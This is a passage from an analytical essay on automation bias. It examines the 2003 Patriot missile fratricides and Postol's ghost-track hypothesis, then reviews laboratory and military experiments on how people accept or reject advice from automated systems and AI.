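About 100 miles to the south, the lead F/A-18's label on Alpha Battery's screen then changed from unknown object to ballistic missile. Alpha had orders to launch, but its officers held fire to examine the flight data and narrowly avoided shooting down a second jet. This is the closest the incidents come to a controlled comparison, because two crews in one battalion received the same kind of wrong label on the same night, and the crew that examined the data did not fire. However, Alpha was further to the rear and had more time, so its restraint does not show that Echo's crew could have done the same.

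According to Riggs's sources, Echo's screen displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once the next day, while the battery was out of contact with the command centre. Echo had authority to shoot, but its officers held fire because they no longer trusted the system. The tracks seem to have been friendly aircraft, but a crew that distrusted the system might also have ignored a real missile.

Riggs's account needs some caution. He writes in one place that Patriot displayed the Tornado as a cruise missile and in another that it displayed the aircraft as a ballistic missile, whereas the RAF inquiry found that it was displayed as an anti-radiation missile. He also reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working, so investigators could not replay what the crews had seen on 2 April.

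### False tracks and Postol's hypothesis

Since before the invasion, Patriot units had been seeing missiles that did not exist. In the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait, Riggs watched soldiers focus on an incoming missile symbol until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Officers sent daily reports about false tracks up the chain of command, and the battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon. A battery in Jordan had the same problem, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, confirms that Patriot sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not share what they knew about such anomalies.

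Patriot batteries had already fired on at least one false track before the Tornado was lost. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes a log from about 12 hours earlier, in which a battery "auto engaged a spurious track. Missile fired before they could override." No aircraft was in the missile's path.

Central Command and Hawley disagree about what kind of error killed White. According to Central Command, the radars detected his jet and the operators mistook it for a missile. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false track, and there was nothing where the computer placed the missile. The PAC-3 interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

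Theodore Postol, a physicist and weapons analyst at MIT, proposed a way an aircraft could produce a false missile track. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, he starts with two similar radars that are in the same operating mode and tracking the same aircraft.

A radar finds an object's distance by timing an echo. It multiplies the delay by the speed of light and halves the result, because the pulse has travelled out and back. Radar A locates an aircraft correctly from its own echo, but a moment later part of a pulse from radar B bounces off the same aircraft towards A. The two pulses look alike, so A processes B's as a late echo of its own. A later echo implies a greater distance, so A registers a second, "ghost" target beyond the real one.

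Postol writes the extra path as dL = c·dt + dR, where c is the speed of light, dt is the time between the pulses and dR is the difference in the distances they travel. The ghost appears dL/2 beyond the aircraft. In his example, the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds after the first. Light covers 30 km in that time, so the ghost appears 15 km too far away. It also appears too high, because A places it along the same upward line of sight. An aircraft 20 km away and 9 km up would produce a ghost 35 km away and nearly 16 km up.

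As the aircraft flies on and the pulses continue, successive ghosts form a path. According to Postol's diagrams, at certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, the path's height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile. Patriot's software would then classify the ghost as a missile.

Postol calls this a hypothesis in his title, although *Machine Failing* presents it as established fact. Hawley also blames interference, and an Army report summarised by the Arms Control Association concluded that electronic signals interfering with one another could have contributed to the F/A-18's loss. But that report was about the large amount of electronic equipment on the battlefield, and interference from any of it would fit its conclusion. Postol had to estimate where the batteries stood, and because the recorders were broken, there was no replay of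 the engagement to test his hypothesis against. Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks.

Geometry is another difficulty for the hypothesis, because a ghost lies beyond the aircraft along each radar's line of sight. Two batteries in different places should therefore show ghosts in different places. The hypothesis explains a false missile on one screen more easily than it explains the same missile appearing at two batteries and a command centre.

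MIT Technology Review reported the ghost-track hypothesis as a partial explanation for both the Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns. *Machine Failing* limits it to the F/A-18, which seems right. The Tornado's descent met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a ghost track isn't needed to explain that shootdown.

Which version is correct matters a good deal for judging automation bias. If Patriot had put a missile label on White's actual jet, the jet's speed could have exposed the error, as the flight data apparently did for Alpha Battery. If Echo was looking at a ghost of the kind Postol describes, the speed would have looked right for a missile. A friendly IFF reply from White would not have helped much, because it would have belonged to a separate track. In that case, the crew could have made every check on the console and still fired.

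### Reprimand or no action

Hawley reports that an Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. The board thought he had enough evidence after the launch to terminate it. In December 2004, a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted" and that there were no plans to punish anyone.

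Both statements can be true, since a board's recommendation is not a decision. Central Command's commander had asked for a review of the findings before their release, and the recommendation may have been dropped during that review. The findings were released more than 20 months after White's death. Hawley does not say whether the director ever received the reprimand.

Hawley considered it unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. The timing supports him. White died only about six seconds after his radio call. The director would have had little more time than that to realise that his order had fired the missiles, find a reason to doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and tell the crew to abort. The order to ready the launchers is easier to criticise, but the fault lay at least partly in a safety measure that turned an order to get ready into an order to fire.

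### Two in eleven or three in twelve

Hawley's 18 per cent is based on eleven engagements: nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, the Tornado and the F/A-18. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* gives the same breakdown: nine missiles intercepted out of nine engaged, plus two fratricides. NBC News reported at least ten missiles downed, but Central Command had also told Arms Control Today that the number was nine, according to *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

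The other common figure is three in 12, or 25 per cent. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) reports that Patriot attacked friendly targets in three of the 12 times the Army used it, and *Machine Failing* gives the figure as a quarter of Patriot's engagements. The extra case is the F-16, which does not belong in a count of launches because that Patriot only locked its radar on to the aircraft and did not fire. A count that included locks would also need to include every other time Patriot radars locked on to allied aircraft, and nobody has published that number.

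Both counts appear to omit the missile fired automatically at the spurious track before the Tornado was lost. Adding it to Hawley's eleven would give three mistaken launches in twelve. This is also 25 per cent, by coincidence, but the calculation is defensible. There may have been other automatic launches at spurious tracks.

Hawley calls all eleven "ballistic missile engagements", but Patriot engaged the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. It engaged the other ten tracks as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were ballistic missiles. One case is too few to give an error rate for the anti-radiation label, but there is no reason to think that 18 per cent was the right figure for either label.

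## How people come to accept a machine's verdict

Ten years before the Patriot shootdowns, psychologists had begun inducing the same kind of mistake in volunteers and airline pilots at simulated controls. They wanted to know why a person with good instruments would act on a computer message that those instruments contradicted, or miss a problem because the computer had not flagged it.

### Where attention goes

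In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence that automation can make people worse at monitoring. Their volunteers used a simplified flight simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engines for faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch the faults that the routine occasionally missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant routine were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those with the variable one.

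The experimenters also ran a version without the steering and fuel tasks. With monitoring as their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable. Blind faith in the machine therefore can't be the whole explanation, because it should have made people miss failures here too. People with several tasks seem to take attention from the one a machine already appears to be doing.

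Boredom is a problem when an operator's only task is monitoring. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer tick round a blank clock face and report the rare jumps that were twice the usual length. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. Researchers have since found this decline, called the *vigilance decrement*, in train driving, industrial process control and the detection of computer intrusions. An operator can be bored for hours and then overloaded for a few minutes in the same shift.

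People who only monitor also lose what the engineer Mica Endsley calls *situation awareness*, which means noticing what is around you, understanding it and predicting what it will do next. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people varying amounts of computer help with navigation decisions and then took the help away. Those who had worked under full automation had noticed the data about as well as anyone, but they understood it less well and took longer to decide for themselves. So an operator who suddenly has to overrule the machine needs time to work out what the picture means, even after watching the screen closely.

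### Six silences and six false instructions

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known laboratory measurement of omission and commission errors in 1999. Skitka describes the set-up in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research programme.

Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

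Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. Students with the aid obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student obeyed none of them.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But the aid was right about 88 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88. The students with the aid also had perfect gauges to check it against, yet they scored less than one point higher than that.

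The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94 per cent of events, but they put the figure at about 81 per cent. Its instructions were right 94 per cent of the time, but they guessed 82 per cent. They still followed its mistakes, so they over-relied on the aid without over-trusting it, at least as far as a questionnaire can measure trust.

Opinions of the aid did make some difference, as students who thought it failed more often seem to have made fewer errors. Skitka measured perceived reliability by asking students how often the aid had failed, and their estimates correlated negatively with the number of errors they made (−0.44 for false instructions obeyed). Her text says that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, which would be odd, and she seems to have reversed the relationship.

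### Not looking, or looking and discounting

A student who obeys a false instruction from the computer may not have looked at the gauge, or she may have read it and decided that the computer was more likely to be right. A bigger gauge would help in the first case but do little in the second.

Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that showed people both sources of information, so nobody could fail to look at either. In one, 70 students imagined flying an airliner with engine trouble. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story that varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges. Following the computer scored +1, and following the gauges scored −1.

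The average was 0.01. People mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Two more scenarios, about a car with an overheating engine and a nuclear reactor, averaged −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't check, since the preference for the computer disappeared once she had done the checking for them.

I would be a stretch to apply that conclusion everywhere.

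It rests on imaginary situations with no time limit, and on reliability figures that real operators seldom have. The averages also combine two groups in the airliner scenario, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. In a 2000 paper, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed commission errors partly to overlooked information and partly to a belief that the aid's judgement was superior.

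In the car and reactor scenarios, one source called for action and the other implied that nothing was wrong. People leaned towards whichever source called for action, whether or not it was the computer. In the reactor scenario, the average was +0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The tendency to favour action was stronger when failing to shut down might release radiation. Someone who fires on a missile symbol may likewise be acting out of fear of what will happen if they don't, and might have fired just as readily in response to a human lookout's shout. The earlier flight experiments could not rule this out, because the aid generally recommended an action while the gauges implied that people should do nothing or something else.

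Professionals are susceptible to automation bias too. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights with automation failures, including a false engine-fire message that the other engine instruments did not support. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This makes it hard for accident investigators to find out whether an operator checked a display by asking, because the operator may sincerely recall that it agreed with the computer when it did not.

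### Sharing the job with a machine

In the 100-event experiment, students who felt that the aid had let them offload responsibility made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions, which is high for a questionnaire. But the students completed it after the flights, so some may have been describing how they had behaved.

If people slacken because they feel someone else is keeping watch, adding a second person might not help. Skitka tested this with 144 students, with half the crews made up of one student and half of two. Adding a second student made no measurable difference to omissions or commissions, which averaged 1.85 and 3.25 out of six across all crews. Each co-pilot was a limited check because they also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, but in a parallel study with professional pilots, bias also persisted in two-person crews.

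People tend to try less hard in a group, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues told some of their pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced errors among students by making them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The results may differ because professional pilots already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them.

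### A loop that runs until something fails

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined these findings into one model. They treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same shift in attention.

The model is a loop. An operator starts with some readiness to rely on the machine, which depends on her own attitudes and on how reliable and consistent the machine has been. When other tasks compete for her attention, that readiness leads her to check the raw data less often, or to look at it without taking it in. Usually nothing goes wrong, because the machine is usually right. She learns that checking was unnecessary, so she is readier to skip it next time. Parasuraman and Manzey described this part of the loop as "learned carelessness".

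When an operator notices a failure, she trusts the machine less and goes back to the raw data. If she misses it, her trust doesn't fall, and the failure may even look like another success. The less she checks, the fewer errors she finds, and the better the machine's record appears.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which radiologists were much less accurate when a machine's suggestions were wrong. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and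 45.5 per cent.

Every reader began with ten correct suggestions, so the experiment does not show how much those suggestions contributed. It does give some reason to doubt that people err mainly by not looking, because the radiologists' whole task was to read the mammogram in front of them. Many of them must have looked at the image and seen what the suggestion had led them to expect.

### Turning against the machine

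People can also trust a machine too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. They called this *algorithm aversion*. People tend to lose more confidence in a machine than in a human adviser after the same mistake.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, used bids to measure how an AI tool's errors affect people's reliance on it. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing that each success would earn them 50 cents. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

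If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, a chance to use it was worth about 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. So people who had seen the tool work well heavily undervalued it, while people who had seen it fail half the time valued it about right. Caution about gambling, or doubt about their own ability to write a good prompt, may explain some of the gap. The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference.

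The circumstances largely explain why people over-rely on a machine in one experiment and avoid it in another. Anthis and colleagues showed participants every error and then a summary of the error rate. In the flight simulators, an error was visible only on a gauge that the student hadn't read, and the joystick task never stopped. Over-reliance seems most likely when errors are rare, checking takes effort and nobody points them out. Aversion follows errors that people can't miss, including repeated false alarms.

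The same people can trust a machine too much in some cases and too little in others. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians judging a reasoning model's output trusted wrong answers in 67 cases and distrusted correct ones in 37.

### Does the term explain anything?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that terms such as "complacency" often just rename what they are supposed to explain. An investigator may conclude that an operator missed a warning because he was complacent, when her only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. "Automation bias" invites the same circular reasoning, since any wrong decision that agrees with a computer can look like a case of it.

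Neville Moray, another human factors researcher, raised a related objection. Nobody can watch every instrument all the time, so even an ideal monitor, who checks each one exactly as often as he should, will miss some failures. A count of missed failures therefore can't show that an operator was complacent. That would require evidence that he checked the instruments less often than the ideal monitor would have.

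I find these objections convincing against a good deal of accident analysis, but less so against the best experiments.

 

In Skitka's experiment, students without the aid caught nearly all of the events that students with it missed, so the difference was due to the aid. Researchers can also test parts of Parasuraman and Manzey's loop separately from the error itself, by recording where people look and which readings they call up.

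Researchers understand the conditions that produce complacency well but lack a strong psychological theory of it, according to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*. The paper offers a computer model that reproduces several of the standard findings, including the effect of constant reliability. For air defence, the effect of time pressure is a bigger gap in the research. Some experiments have found that people in a hurry rely on the machine more, as one would expect, but others have found that they rely on it less, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists.

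### AI advisers that argue their case

The aids in the early experiments produced short messages. Current AI systems can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer, and people often accept it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI that was wrong about half the time. They accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time, according to figures quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. People were more likely to go along with the AI if they trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence or enjoyed thinking less. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", though they accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

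Effort matters here, as it did in the simulators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice given to one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

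An AI's explanation may not keep people from accepting its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a system that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians answered each question alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the system's answer and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

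The citations made a large difference when the physician was right and the system was wrong. Physicians who thought that none of the citations supported the system's answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and a physician already persuaded by the system may judge its citations more favourably. Chanda and colleagues argue that the physicians did not defer indiscriminately, because overall they resisted about 65 per cent of the wrong advice they could have resisted. A physician who reads a source and finds it persuasive has at least looked for evidence, but the system she was checking had also chosen that evidence.

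Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to solve, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Each group had 25 people.

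Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments made people accept answers whether or not they were right, but their figures only partly support this. People who saw just the answer accepted about 54 per cent of wrong answers and 61 per cent of correct ones. With a reasoning trace, acceptance of correct answers rose to 76 per cent, while acceptance of wrong answers hardly changed. People accepted about 58 per cent of wrong answers with a one-sided argument and about 47 per cent with arguments on both sides. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of this size could easily be noise.

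Explanations have a mixed record in other studies. Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations did reduce over-reliance, but only where checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem. That fits the older experiments well, since people have the same reason not to check an explanation if checking it takes as long as solving the problem.

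Most of these studies used planted errors or error rates far higher than a working system would have, so their percentages don't carry over to ordinary use. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign of wholesale copying. Specialists' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had assessed the patient beforehand, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. But the chatbot's assessments contained no planted errors, so the trial could not show whether the doctors would have caught one.

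## Experiments with military tasks and personnel

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, identified aircraft in a test and then received advice that was wrong about half the time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as the civilians did. This is the best recent evidence on automation bias among future officers, and it is more encouraging than most research on students and doctors. The gap is probably real, but it is much less clear that military training produced it.

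### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft, five easier and five harder, and had to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. A guide showed them how to tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They had either ten or seven seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

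The main comparison uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could see enough to check it. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI and practice scores. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap. The paper also reports 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but those are shares of all the AI trials, including the ones where the advice was right.

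The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice, with no time limit, they got 77 per cent of the pictures right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce. With only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only a person who started with the right one. The civilians therefore had fewer right answers that the AI could change, yet they switched away from more of them. If practice scores are a fair guide to first answers in the test, the civilians gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI disagreed, and the cadets about a ninth.

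But the civilians may have followed the AI because they couldn't tell the aircraft apart, and someone who knows he is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. In that case, the cadets' advantage had little to do with how they regard machines. The adjustment for practice scores is evidence against this explanation, since the gap remained after it and the scores themselves predicted nothing. However, five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment can't rule the explanation out.

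The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the civilians. Forty-five per cent of the invited cadets volunteered, and they earned a tiny bonus on a course mark for taking part. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because both groups saw the same pictures, but people's idea of what an AI can do had changed a lot in that time. The researchers accept that they cannot prove that training made the difference.

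The paper's other main finding is that cadets and civilians were equally prone to algorithm aversion, rejecting correct advice in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. These figures are hard to believe because only about half the trials contained correct advice, so both groups would have had to reject roughly nine-tenths of it.

The likely reason is how the researchers counted trials. They say they kept only the trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, would produce about 519 trials with advice, and they report 516. The civilian total matches in the same way, so the count seems to include every easier trial with AI advice. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept her answer would count as having rejected good advice. This doesn't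 affect the comparison of wrong advice, but we can learn almost nothing from the aversion figures.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct. A military unit is in much the same position if it receives a system with a good test report but the tests did not cover the conditions in which the unit will use it.

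### Does knowing about AI help?

The civilians came from an earlier survey by two of the same researchers, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft test to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to avoid it, people who know a little to rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about the right amount.

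The estimated chance of switching after AI advice did peak in the middle of the scale of familiarity with AI. It was 19 per cent among people with the least familiarity, 29 per cent in the middle and 22 per cent among those with the most. Plotted against scores on a short quiz about AI, the chance of switching followed a flatter curve, rising from 22 to 25 per cent and then falling to 16 per cent.

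The curve shows who relied on the AI but not who relied on it too much, because a switch counted whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants had got barely more than half of their practice pictures right, and the advice was also right half the time, so on average nobody could gain much by switching or by refusing to. The upper end of the curve is also based on very few people, since only 25 out of roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

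Among the cadets and the younger civilians, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The analysis tested for a linear relationship, so it could have missed one that rises and then falls, but it does not support the idea that the cadets did better because they had learned more about AI.

Horowitz and Kahn had justified testing the public by saying there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently, but the West Point results suggest there was. Whatever the cause, applying the civilian percentages to soldiers probably overstates how often they would follow bad advice in this particular task.

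### Seeing the advice first

Everyone in the aircraft test answered before receiving the AI's input. Patriot operators could not make a judgment first, because the symbol on their screens was the computer's classification.

Research for the US Army on spotting camouflaged soldiers suggests that the order matters. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma. Each slide appeared for three-quarters of a second, and about half contained a soldier. A "contrast detector" also indicated whether a soldier was present, and the students knew that it was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on their group.

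In one experiment students received the detector's answer before giving their own. Their error rate was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, and this difference did not depend on the detector's reliability. In other experiments students answered first. At the end they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81 per cent chose their own answers.

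Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on an aid when its answer comes first and under-rely on it when its answer comes second. The evidence for under-reliance is convincing, since the students turned down money, but the evidence for over-reliance is not, at least on these numbers. A student who always followed the detector would have an error rate of 1 when it was wrong and 0 when it was right, while one who ignored it would have about the same rate in both cases. The students' error rates were 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, much closer to what we would expect if they had ignored it.

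Students with the 90 per cent detector would have erred on 10 per cent of slides if they had followed it blindly. If the reported rates applied to that group, its members erred on about 14 per cent, so they would have done better by trusting the detector more. The detector clearly influenced the students, and some of that influence did harm, but the designers wanted a good aid to influence its users.

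Participants also faced different decisions in the two kinds of experiment. In one, they judged a single slide with a hint on the screen, and in the other, they bet on themselves or a machine for ten slides. Pride may affect the bet more. The order of the advice is therefore a plausible explanation for the reversal, but the researchers did not isolate its effect.

Differences in the tasks and aids may help explain why results vary so much between studies. In Skitka's flight simulator, students followed 65 per cent of false instructions, nearly eight times the cadets' rate for wrong advice. Her students had a continuous joystick task and an aid that was usually right, and they did not have to commit to an answer before seeing its instructions. The cadets had an unreliable adviser, looked at one picture at a time, and had already committed to an answer when they received advice. A Patriot crew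 with a screen full of tracks was in a situation closer to that of Skitka's students.

### Wrong recommendations and wrong information

The form of the advice also matters. Parasuraman's *Adaptive Automation* describes two experiments that compared machines that recommend actions with machines that only help people understand the situation. In one of them, from 1990, Crocoll and Coury had volunteers identify and engage targets in an air-defence task. One aid gave information about a target's status, and another recommended an identification. The aid's mistakes harmed performance more when it made recommendations.

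Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman ran a fuller version in 2007. Volunteers looked at a map of a simulated battlefield, picked out the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to attack it. One aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distances between units, and left the choice to the person. Of the three other aids, one ranked all the pairings, one gave the best three, and one gave only the best. The aids were right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

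When the aids were right, recommendations helped more than information did, and recommending the single best choice helped most. Recommendations also made people faster. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the plain list. It fell further with the 80 per cent aid than with the 60 per cent one, presumably because people stop looking for errors when they rarely see them.

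Parasuraman recommends keeping the automation of high-risk decisions at a "moderate level" that leaves room for the operator. The experiment supports a stricter limit, because even the mildest recommendation, a ranked list of every option, caused the same kind of harm. Without recommendations, however, people decide more slowly and do worse whenever the machine is right, which in a decent system is most of the time.

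Weapon designers faced this trade-off when the US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. If a new target appears, someone has to choose which missile to divert. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested paper printouts of a possible display on 64 engineering undergraduates. After about an hour and a half of training, each student solved one problem with a plain table of missiles and targets and another with icons that ranked the three best missiles. Classmates timed them with stopwatches.

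For half the students, the top-ranked missile was the wrong choice because of a piece of intelligence that the computer's formula could not account for. The icons made students much faster but not significantly more accurate overall. Students whose icons were wrong made more mistakes than students whose icons were right, but took no longer, as one would expect if few of them stopped to reconcile the intelligence with the ranking.

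This is weaker evidence than Rovira's. Each student saw the icons only once, and those with wrong icons also had an extra fact to work into their answer, so they may have had a harder problem. The researchers compared the groups with a test meant for paired answers from the same people, but the groups contained different students, so the reported probability of 0.024 is questionable. The result still affected the next prototype, in which Cummings and Guerlain had the computer filter out missiles that could not reach the target and leave the rest unranked.

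Patriot's classification of a track is formally information, because it describes an object and leaves the crew to decide what to do. But under the self-defence rules of 2003, the symbol for an anti-radiation missile worked as a recommendation to fire. The experiments suggest that mistakes in such a label do more harm than mistakes in a display that shows the evidence first.

### Serving aviators under workload

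Nearly all of these participants were students or members of the public. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 active-duty military aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The aviators performed four simulated flying tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any of the four to automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable, on their own initiative or when the system prompted them.

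The aviators' self-reported trust in automation did not predict how much they used it. This held for both their general attitude toward automation and their trust in the particular system after each trial. The task mattered more, with aviators more likely to hand over tracking and resource management than the other tasks. They also followed more of the system's prompts when they rated their workload higher.

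With only 17 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use. The workload result is a correlation, and accepting a prompt may itself have led aviators to rate the task as harder. Still, the finding agrees with Skitka's, in which students underestimated their aid and relied on it anyway. If it holds for Patriot crews, asking operators whether they trust the system would be a poor way to predict whether they will question it under a heavy workload.

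Greater use of the automation was associated with higher task scores, by about one point for each extra 10 per cent of use, but it did not make the work feel easier. The task involved no weapons or decisions to shoot, so the results are more relevant to reliance on automation in general than to mistaken engagements.

### Would a crew under threat behave the same way?

The volunteers in these experiments were in no danger and did not risk killing anyone. Most worked alone, and none took orders from a headquarters. Some of these differences from combat would make a real crew more likely than the volunteers to accept a false label, and others could make it either more or less likely.

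The aircraft test reproduced only part of the time pressure on a Patriot crew. Volunteers had seven or ten seconds, which is close to Hawley's figure for the Tornado engagement but well short of the Board of Inquiry's one minute. They spent that time looking at an aircraft, whereas a Patriot crew had to decide whether to doubt a label, find the data that might contradict it and perhaps call someone. The test imitates a snap judgement fairly well but provides little evidence of how a crew would use a minute.

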